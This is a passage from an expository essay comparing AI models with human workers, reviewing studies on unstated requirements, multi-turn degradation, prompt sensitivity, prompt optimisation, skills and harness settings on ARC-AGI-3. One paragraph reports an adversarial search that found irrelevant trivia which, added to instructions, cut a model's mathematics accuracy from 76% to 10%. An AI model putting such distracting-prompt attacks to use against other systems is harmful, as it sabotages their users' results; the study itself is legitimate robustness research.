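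Errors are also distributed differently among people than among copies of a model. Suppose twenty clerks process 1,000 invoices and make mistakes on 2% of them. The errors will probably be of several kinds, and one clerk may notice another's. If twenty copies of one model do the same work with the same error rate, all the errors could involve one supplier's unusual date format, and a twenty-first copy checking the invoices might approve every one. But once someone finds the fault, a single new instruction may fix it for every copy, whereas twenty clerks would each have to remember it.

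A regular error like this is the easiest kind to plan for, because the organisation can send that supplier's invoices elsewhere. Scattered errors are manageable if they are obvious or if someone reviews everything. The worst errors look like good work and appear on one run but not the next, as when a model on APEX-Agents searched a project's messages in one attempt and ignored them in another. The manager can't avoid these errors in advance and has to check the good work as well to find them.

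Models are easier to test repeatedly than people are, and organisations could make more use of this. Testers can run a model hundreds of times on the same task, each time from a clean start, and record where it fails. They can't do this with an accountant, who gets tired and remembers the answer. An organisation could therefore know a model's failure rates far better than those of its own staff, although the results go out of date when the developer replaces the model.

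### Making the comparison fairer

Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines and argue that most claims of "superhuman" performance rest on weak comparisons. They offer a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, has similar requirements. Testers should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how the human test differed from the model's.

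Preparing people more than models for a test can reverse the result. Earlier research had found that people were better than models at sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty", where each verb has to agree with the right noun. But the people had received instructions and training before the test, and the models had not. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt with much less content than the human training, and they consistently outperformed the people. A reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

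New employees get an induction, see examples and ask questions, and nobody concludes that they lack the ability. That is a good argument against treating every helpful prompt as cheating. If a model needs a page of instructions once and then handles a thousand cases, the page is an induction that takes little effort.

Lampinen's comparison doesn't show that the original complaint was mistaken, because it concerns what models can do after suitable preparation, and a customer with a brief request wants to know what happens without it. A person trained in one office also applies much of what they learned there to the next task, including habits that nobody thought to write down. If a model needs a new page of instructions for every new kind of task, and only a specialist can write it, then matching the test conditions for people and models leaves out the specialist's work, which the customer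 has to pay for.

Comparing one person with one model also leaves out review. Even if the two were equally reliable, the person's firm could still be the safer choice because a second person reads everything before it goes out. A comparison meant to guide delegation should include the reviewers each would have in practice.

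## Why do models need instructions that a competent person does not?

A careful prompt mostly supplies what a competent colleague would know, look up, ask about or learn on the job. A model can fall short in any of these ways, and fixing one gap may not fix another. For example, giving a model access to a firm's email won't help if it never opens the email.

### Requirements nobody stated

Every request leaves things out. Someone who asks for a week's itinerary in China would probably like a reminder about visas, but few people would think to ask for one. A person fills such gaps from experience, while a model relies on defaults from its training, which only sometimes match what the user wants.

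Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: advising travellers, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Some came from prompts that developers had published, and at least one human annotator had judged each requirement important. In the main comparison, each prompt stated 10 of the 20. The researchers then checked the outputs for all 20, using scripts or a language model whose verdicts agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

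Yang and colleagues counted a requirement as guessed if the model met it at least 98% of the time without an instruction. Models did this in 41.1% of cases. They guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning about bad weather. Most good writing follows the same few format rules, so training has probably taught models to follow them by default. The conditional requirements are closer to what a travel agent learns to remember with experience.

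The guesses also sometimes got worse when a model was updated. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3. Success fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that is easy to skim. A short prompt that worked with the May version could therefore have failed with the August one.

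Models meet each requirement less reliably when a prompt lists many, so stating everything is only a partial remedy. When a prompt stated one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. If those failures were independent, GPT-4o would meet all 19 only about 5% of the time. A few requirements conflicted with one another, but models also dropped some that had no obvious conflict, such as using analogies and examples. Yang and colleagues got modest improvements from software that searches for the requirements worth stating and leaves out those the model already meets.

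They didn't test people, and a competent person new to the job would also miss some of their requirements. Nobody can guess that a particular shop wants its customer support details in every product description. A person who doesn't need to be told has often worked there for a while, and a model that misses such requirements is doing no worse than a good new employee on the first day.

Vague requests also make agents inconsistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each of the everyday computer tasks in OSWorld, then rewrote the instructions to state the conditions for success explicitly. The share of tasks completed on all three runs (pass^3) rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they based the clarifications on the tasks' grading programs, which ordinary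 users don't have. Some of the improvement therefore comes from revealing what those programs check.

They also let the agents retry up to five times. When told only that they had failed, GPT-5 and Claude did about as well as in a single attempt with clear instructions. When a simulated user explained what was wrong, both did better than that, and Kimi 2.5 went from 35.7% to 63.4%. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which covers 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks, also reports that the quality of the task description affected consistency more than the choice of model did.

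### Information that is there but not looked up

When a task in APEX-Agents 1.1 is ambiguous, the answer is usually somewhere in the project's emails, spreadsheets or documentation, as it would be in an office. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of runs, even though the instructions had told them where to look.

Models likely need these instructions because nothing goes visibly wrong when they fail to look for unstated conventions. Suppose a bank always values companies using the median of comparable firms, but the request doesn't mention this. An agent that uses the mean gets a plausible number and no error message. A banker would hesitate over that choice, perhaps because they have had work sent back for it before.

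If an agent takes an important step only sometimes, its reliability suffers badly. An agent that searches in 15% of runs, independently each time, has a 0.05% chance of searching in all four runs of a task. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, which searches in 93.1% of runs, the chance is 75%. Bennett and colleagues found that the gap between pass@4 (success in at least one of four runs) and pass^4 (success in all four) was much wider on the new version of the test than on the old one. Their repairs to the test had made more tasks solvable, but models often solved those tasks on only some runs.

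Searching alone isn't enough. Gemini models searched most often, but Claude models generally made better use of what they found. The measured benefit of searching may also be too high, because runs in which the agent searches may be more thorough in other ways. Bennett and colleagues compared runs of the same task, so the benefit can't be explained by agents searching more on easy tasks, but only an experiment that forced some runs to search would settle how much of it comes from searching itself.

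The most direct fix is to stop letting the model decide whether to search. The harness can load the relevant messages before work starts, or reject any answer until the agent has searched. A manager does something similar by telling a new analyst to check last year's file first, but software can enforce the rule every time.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often start with a rough request and add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handle this. The study took 600 tasks from existing tests, including programming, database queries, commands to software tools and school mathematics, and split each request into pieces.

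In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the divided version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact in each message. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered will have said three hours instead of the correct five.

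Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each task. Scores were 39% lower on average when the request was split across several messages. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o fell from 93.0% to 59.1%. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the same pieces came as a bulleted list in a single message, so most of the drop came from spreading the request over several messages rather than from rewording it. In a smaller experiment, splitting a request across just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

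The loss can be divided into a drop in *aptitude* and a rise in *unreliability*. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a task, and unreliability is the gap between that and the 10th percentile. When requests arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by only 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical task, good and bad runs were about 50 points apart.

This split between aptitude and unreliability shows that models could usually still do the tasks, much as a high pass@k would, but it doesn't show that unreliability is a separate cause of failure. When every run simply passes or fails, the 90th percentile is a pass if about two of the ten runs succeed. A model whose chance of success fell from 95% to 50% on every task would therefore keep almost all its aptitude by this measure, while its unreliability would rise sharply.

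The conversations are better evidence of the causes. Models tended to propose a full answer too early and fill in the missing facts with assumptions. They then kept relying on that answer after new messages contradicted it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Models that reason at length before answering did no better, perhaps because their replies were a third longer, which left room for more assumptions.

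Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received the complete request at once. It didn't help much when the request came in pieces, where about 30 points of unreliability remained even with the simulated user's temperature also set to zero. Small differences in an early reply change every message that follows.

Newer models still have the problem. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated four of the six kinds of task and revealed the pieces in a natural order, whereas Laban's team had sometimes jumbled them. GPT-5.2 still fell from over 90% to 48.5%. In September, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran all six kinds in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older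 GPT-4o. These losses are smaller than those Liu's team found, partly because Li's team included summaries, a task on which models lose little. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that access to documents improves the answers but doesn't remove the gap.

Liu and colleagues dispute that models become unreliable in conversation. They argue that users express themselves in fragments, that models interpret each fragment as an average user would have meant it, and that scaling can't recover information the user never gave. The last point is true, but it can't explain these results, because the user has revealed every piece by the end of a full conversation, and models do well when the same pieces arrive together.

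Their remedy supports this objection. A second model reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. It follows general rules that another model drew from five past examples of each kind of task. GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, recovering more than half of what it had lost, although the rewriter had no extra facts about the current task. One rule was to take numbers only from the user's messages and ignore the AI's replies.

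Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures, a net gain of under six percentage points. Some of these results would have changed even in a rerun with the original replies left in. Across all tasks, the replacement recovered only about a seventh of the average loss. It helped a lot with commands to software tools but hurt results in programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. A model's earlier replies therefore cause some of the loss, but deleting all of them is not a good way to fix it.

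For now, users do best by gathering all the details and starting a new conversation with one complete message. Having software repeat the user's earlier messages at every turn is less effective, raising GPT-4o's score only from 59.1% to 65.3%. Training looks more promising. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), five small open models learned to wait until they had the details and then answer as they would have answered a complete request, which closed most of the gap.

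### Wording and format

During training, a model learns to continue many kinds of text, such as quizzes, legal opinions and forum arguments. The prompt affects which kind it continues. For example, GPT-3 answered nonsense questions when the prompt opened like a quiz. Developers now train models further on instructions and good replies, which makes a helpful answer the default. But "look over this contract" could still lead to a summary, a list of risks or a corrected draft, and small changes in wording change how likely each one is.

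Liu and colleagues express this as a sum over the possible meanings of a request:

chance of a good result = sum over meanings of (chance the model adopts that meaning × chance of a good result given that meaning)

Suppose the user wants a list of risks and neither of the other two would do. If the model interprets the request that way 60% of the time, and does the job well in 95% of those cases, it succeeds 57% of the time. Asking for "a list of risks" could raise this to nearly 95% without the model getting any better at law. The formula is a simplification, since a model needn't settle on one meaning before it starts writing, but it shows why a few words can change the success rate so much.

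Format can also make a task harder. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank applied an idea from child psychology to language models. A child may know the answer but fail a test because it also requires other skills, such as following complicated instructions. They compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability, for instance asking a model to produce an answer or only to choose between two. The more demanding tests lowered scores, especially for smaller models and those with less training. Similarly, Laban and colleagues found that turning requests into bulleted lists reduced small models' performance most. A prompt that seems to teach a small model something may only make the task less demanding, which helps strong models less.

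Researchers have probably exaggerated how much wording matters, because many of their tests accept answers only in a fixed form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. Under a traditional scoring method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, Google's small Gemma 2 model scored from 25% to 90% on one set of science questions, depending on the template. When another language model judged whether the written answer was right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The template made little difference on mathematics problems even with automatic marking, because that marking already recognised equivalent answers.

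Hua and colleagues conclude that models seem sensitive to wording largely because of how their answers are marked. That holds for average scores, but results on individual questions varied more. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, and only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompt templates. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Averages stay steady because a new wording makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. A tester comparing models can ignore these changes, but they matter to someone who asks a single question in a single wording.

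AI judges are sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two versions of a judge's instructions that mean the same thing. Across ten questions, one judge preferred the same response under both versions eight times, and the other seven times. The sample is tiny, but switching to an AI judge may move some of the sensitivity to wording from the model to the marking.

Strict marking can't explain every case. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the computer's environment but kept the tasks the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%, and GPT-5's fell by less. A person would hardly notice such changes. Developers could make models less sensitive to them by varying appearance and wording during training. A simpler option for users is to name the kind of result they want.

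### No learning from practice

The causes described so far would matter less if a model needed each correction only once. In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models' inability to learn on the job is a major obstacle to using them like employees. Patel had spent many hours getting models to do editorial chores such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and found that they started out fairly good but did not improve as a person would. Patel thought that repeatedly rewriting the prompt was a poor substitute for learning.

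A trained network stays fixed during use, so a correction affects only the conversation it appears in, unless someone saves it and supplies it again. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing notes for the next one, who must then play from the notes alone. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

The saxophone example suits Patel's argument because playing one depends on physical skill that is hard to put into words. Much of what an office worker learns can be written down, such as which clients want a phone call and whether the firm uses the median. Written notes also remain after the developer replaces the model, whereas Yang and colleagues showed that unwritten habits may be lost.

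The evidence on notes is mixed. A model derived Liu and colleagues' rewriting rules by comparing failed conversations with successful requests, which is a kind of learning from practice, and five examples of each kind of task were enough to help a great deal. Mem0, memory software that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, helped much less. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the rewriting rules raised it to 73.9%. The conversation already contained the facts, but the model lacked a good way of using them.

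Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues came closer to Patel's scenario by having agents repeat the same computer tasks with plans based on their earlier runs. After two rounds, pass^3, the share of tasks an agent completes on all three runs, had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi 2.5, but had fallen from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent still failed at least a third of the tasks at least once, whereas a person who had already done a short computer task successfully would presumably manage it again nearly every time.

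This supports Patel's view that notes are a weak substitute for practice, at least for the models and methods tested. But nobody in these studies gave a model the equivalent of six months' notes from one office, so the results don't show how much such notes could help. The alternative is to keep training the model on an organisation's work, which could teach it things that are hard to write down. That requires examples of good work and a way to check that the new training hasn't damaged other abilities.

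### Random and repeated failures

A model that fails a task on two runs out of five has a different problem from one that makes the same mistake on all five. Mehta (2026), in *Consistency Amplifies*, ran three models five times on each of ten software tasks from SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved most consistently and succeeded in 58% of runs. GPT-5 varied about twice as much and succeeded in 32%, while Llama 3.1 70B varied most and succeeded in 4%.

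Claude was also consistent in its mistakes. Mehta attributes 71% of its failures to making the same wrong assumption on every run of a task. Claude failed 21 of its 50 runs, so 71% is 15 runs, or three tasks that it failed all five times. Three tasks are far too few to estimate how common such failures are.

Consistent behaviour is still weak evidence that an agent is right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that took at most two different sequences of actions over repeated runs of a task were right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when they took four or more. Some of this gap arises because agents are both more consistent and more often right on easy tasks. On easy tasks alone, the gap shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

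Trying again or comparing several runs helps with random failures because some of the runs are good. It doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, and five matching wrong answers may even persuade someone that the answer is right. Fixing a repeated mistake requires a change, such as adding a missing requirement, getting a correction from someone who knows the job, or using a different model.

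Agents still fail when the randomness is removed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used software that prevents the usual rounding differences. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. An agent that always takes its most probable path will make an occasional mistake either every time or never, depending on whether that path includes the mistake.

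Whether a failure looks random also depends on who sees it. Hua and colleagues always took the most probable token, so a user who repeated a question in the same words would generally have got the same answer, right or wrong. But for 27% of questions, whether the answer was judged correct depended on the prompt template. On such a question, one user might get the same wrong answer each time, while a company whose thousand users word it differently would see the model sometimes get it right.

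APEX-Agents 1.1 has examples of both kinds of failure. An agent that searches the messages on one run but not the next fails at random. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent of the top models, had a lower pass@4 than others with a similar pass@1, so more of its failures were on tasks it failed every time.

Counting failures won't always separate the two kinds of failure. An agent with a 30% chance of success will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time by chance. Reading the failed attempts side by side is more informative. If the agent used the mean to value the company in all five, it probably needs to know about the median, but if the attempts contain five unrelated slips, a longer prompt is unlikely to help.

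## How much do better prompts and better software around the model recover?

Researchers measure the effect of a better prompt by running one model on the same tasks with two different prompts, and they can test a harness the same way. In some of these comparisons the change made results worse, and in one it raised a score from 17.5% to 98%. For someone who simply asks, the value of a gain depends on who has to do the extra work, how often, and whether the gain carries over to tasks that nobody looked at while tuning.

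### Telling the model to check its work

GPT-5 lost many GDPval comparisons because of obvious formatting faults, so Patwardhan and colleagues wrote over 600 words of general instructions to go with every task. GPT-5 had to turn each document or slide deck into images and look at every page for missing or overlapping text. It also had to match each part of the request to a part of the work, and fix any problem before submitting.

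With the new instructions, GPT-5 checked how its work looked in 97% of cases, up from 15%. Its win rate against the professionals rose by five percentage points. Black squares, which had spoiled over half of its PDFs, disappeared. Careful checking probably contributed little to that fix, because the instructions also banned a special hyphen that displays badly on some computers and specified which program to use for making PDFs.

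The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%. By then GPT-5 was looking at nearly all of its work, and the instructions called every formatting error a major issue and said there was no time limit. The model must often have missed the remaining errors or failed to fix them, and stronger wording is unlikely to help with either problem.

A five-point gain in the win rate is still useful. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average. Suppose they try the model once, review its work, and do the task themselves whenever the model's version isn't better than theirs. Each extra point then saves 1% of 404 minutes, so five points save about 20 minutes per task. That makes the instructions well worth writing if they are reused on every task, but for a single slide deck it would be better to fix the slides by hand.

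Patwardhan and colleagues also cut the briefs to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. They report this only for GPT-5, not for professionals given the same short briefs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss is specific to models.

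### Wording that helps one question and hurts another

General tips about wording are much less dependable than instructions about the work. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that being polite to a model sometimes improved its performance and sometimes lowered it, and that restricting the form of the answer also had mixed effects. They conclude that it is hard to predict whether an approach will help with a particular question. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes similarly mixed results for telling a model to play a role, such as a policy analyst.

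Meincke and colleagues also show that how well a model appears to do depends heavily on the standard for passing. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, and a tester asks it 100 times. The model will almost certainly pass if it only has to be right on most attempts, but it has a 0.6% chance of being right on all 100. A prompt that raised its success rate to 99.9% would make almost no difference under the first standard, but would raise its chance of passing to about 90% under the second. So a finding that a prompt "has no effect" may just mean that the tester chose a lenient standard.

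Nobody can fully explain which details of a prompt matter. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that models can be highly sensitive to details that have no obvious reason to matter. In its own trial, combining an automated search for prompts with human revision gave the best results. It also recommends that the person tuning the prompt work with someone who knows the subject, which is sensible but takes more work than writing a brief request.

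### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

If people can't tell in advance which prompt will work, they will try several and keep the best. That prompt's score then overstates how well it will do on new tasks. Suppose that twenty prompts all have a true success rate of 60%, and that someone tests each of them on 50 tasks. The best will score about 73% on average, purely by luck, but will average 60% on new tasks. With 500 tasks, the best would score about 64%, so larger tests reduce the problem without removing it.

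This is *selection bias*, and it affected much of the early excitement about GPT-3. Researchers said that the model could learn a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, but they had often used many more examples, with known answers, to choose the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho tested what happened without those extra examples. They had about a dozen candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of factual question, such as where someone was born, and chose among them by applying standard statistical methods to only five examples.

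The chosen prompts closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most of the nine models, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. About 27% of the time, choosing a prompt this way lowered accuracy by around 13%. With the chosen prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 occasionally did 40% worse than with the average prompt.

Those models are long obsolete, but anyone with five old leases and a dozen possible prompts faces the same difficulty today. The remedy is three separate sets of examples: one for writing prompts, one for choosing between them, and one kept unused until the end. Only the score on the last set fairly estimates how well the prompt will work for a user. Many people who want help with a task don't have even one of these sets.

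Evaluators have begun to treat this sort of tuning as an experiment that needs controls. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025. At a minimum, such an experiment needs a plain prompt for comparison, test tasks that weren't used for tuning, and a record of how many prompts people tried and how long it took, so that readers can judge how much effort a gain required.

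By these standards, the GDPval instructions are a borderline case. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote them after seeing how GPT-5 failed, but say that they apply generally and aren't fitted to particular questions. Most of the text is consistent with this, but a few lines concern the test's own setup, such as those that limit the final message to four sentences and rule out links because the graders' interface doesn't support them. An ordinary user would need to replace those lines.

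### Software that rewrites the prompt

Software can do much of the tuning itself if it has examples and a way to score the results. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method.

1. Start with a simple prompt, and divide the examples into a set for learning and a set for choosing between prompts.
2. Run the prompt on a few learning examples. Record what the model did, its score and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of the criteria it failed.
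3. Give this record to a language model, which works out in words what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If it does better than the old one, score it on the whole choosing set and add it to a pool.
5. Pick a prompt from the pool and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out. Then return the prompt with the best average on the choosing set.

In step 5, GEPA chooses a prompt using scores on individual examples in the choosing set. It finds the prompts with the top score on each example and discards any prompt that another one beats on some examples and matches on the rest. It then picks at random from those left, favouring prompts that lead on more examples. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it solves something the others don't. If the search always picks the prompt with the best average so far, it tends to get stuck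 making small changes to one idea. On four kinds of task with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA's rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best average.

One system that Agrawal and colleagues tuned with GEPA searches for documents twice to answer a question. The original prompt for the second search just told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version tells the model to search for whatever is still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A competent researcher would do this without being told. GEPA derived the instruction from failed runs, without an expert writing it.

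The table gives results for GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, on tasks that GEPA had not used to develop or choose prompts. For the last column, Agrawal and colleagues tuned the prompts on the weaker Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Task | Original prompt | Tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini | Tuned on Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need two searches (HotpotQA) | 38.0% | 69.0% | 65.7% |
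| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 47.8% | 52.7% | 49.8% |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 46.3% | 51.7% | 54.7% |
| Getting help without revealing private data (PUPA) | 78.6% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 49.3% | 59.3% | 52.7% |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench) | 58.2% | 64.1% | 59.3% |
| Average | 53.0% | 65.2% | 62.0% |

About three-quarters of the average gain remained when the prompts were used with another model. Most of it came from tasks where a prompt can describe a procedure. The mathematics prompts lost most of their benefit on the new model.

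GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per task on Qwen3 8B, mostly to score candidate prompts, and raised the model's average score by 9.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues also adjusted the model's weights, which took 24,000 runs per task and raised the average by 3.7 points. However, every task came with a program that could score the results. An insurer with thousands of old claims and known outcomes could build a similar program, but a person with one contract to review could not.

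The search can also return a worse prompt. A variant of GEPA that combines parts of different prompts cut Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench from 36.9% to 28.2%. Since the software returned the combined prompt, it must have scored well on the examples used to choose between prompts.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, searching for an addition to the prompt that would lower accuracy the most without contradicting the task. It found one that mentions a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. When this trivia was added to its instructions, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 mathematics problems fell from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its response by copying the answer placeholder from the instructions instead of filling in the number, as a person would have done. The result shows that a model with a respectable average score can still be far from robust, although this exact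 trivia is very unlikely to appear in ordinary use.

### Procedures that an agent can look up

A firm can put some of what it knows into *skills* instead of the prompt. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of work, sometimes with templates or small programs. The harness shows the agent a short description of each skill, and the agent opens the ones that seem relevant. This suits people who make brief requests, because whoever wrote the skill has already done the work of writing detailed instructions.

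*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and office work. Each combination ran three times on each task, with and without skills written by people. The requests never mentioned the skills. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, so the skills removed about a quarter of the failures. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

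On one task, a skill raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%. Skills raised pass rates by 28.8 points in natural science, but by only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models already know the usual procedures in the latter two fields. In finance, agents with skills still passed only a third of the time.

Skills that models wrote for themselves lowered performance. Li and colleagues had an agent read a task and write skills for it without solving it, then gave those skills to a fresh copy of the agent. All three combinations they tested scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas human-written skills had raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes the second agent never found the new skills, and sometimes the skills were wrong but confidently worded.

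Yet a language model also writes GEPA's prompts, and those help. The main difference is probably that GEPA tests each draft and keeps it only if it improves results on scored examples. The agents in SkillsBench had to guess what good instructions would contain, and an agent that already knew would have needed the instructions less. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

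The most comprehensive skills added only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact ones and 21.5 for standard-length ones. People may write longer skills for harder tasks, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that models drop more requirements as the list grows. Skills also lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In some cases the skill prescribed an elaborate method when the agent's own simpler one worked better.

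The average gain of 16.6 points is more than most users should expect. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Their skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills in general. Some of the most useful skills also described file formats that the grading program checked, which helps customers whose systems need the same format but otherwise only helps with the test. The test has since changed, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions.

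How much a skill helps an agent depends on the agent's harness. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of the time in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and 42.1% in the open-source harness OpenHands. With skills, it passed 61.2% of the time in Claude Code but only 53.1% in OpenHands. A firm that tested its skills with this model in Claude Code and then used them in OpenHands would lose more than a third of the benefit.

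### A harness that forgets

The biggest measured effect of a harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people. When it launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, which still seemed oddly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics.

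OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

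OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, replaces old material with a summary when the record gets too long. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

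In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on games that are not public, using both its standard harness and one with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
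| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's settings, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. Those settings also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run, because a model that retains its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, though Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score also required the special set-up. On the standard harness, it scored 70.3%.

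The model and the harness both made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings in July and scored only 38.3%, although on different games. On the standard harness alone, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far, and comparing July's 7.8% with September's 99.9% mixes the two effects. The March scores are harder to compare with later ones because ARC Prize originally measured models against the second-best human player on each game and now uses the median.

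A special harness could be considered coaching. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, rules out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if they are open to every user, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's two settings meet this standard. It is less clear how to treat the result from Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness and reports a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, against an official 30.16%. A vendor's test of its own product is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's comparison, but it suggests that OpenAI's models aren't the only ones that score lower than they could with the standard harness.

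The higher score is more relevant to people who want good results with little effort, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, retain reasoning and use compaction automatically. The standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions. It also shows that developers who connect a model to their own software can lose a third of its performance through a setting they didn't know about. Neither score is much evidence of how well a model drafts contracts, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

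### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

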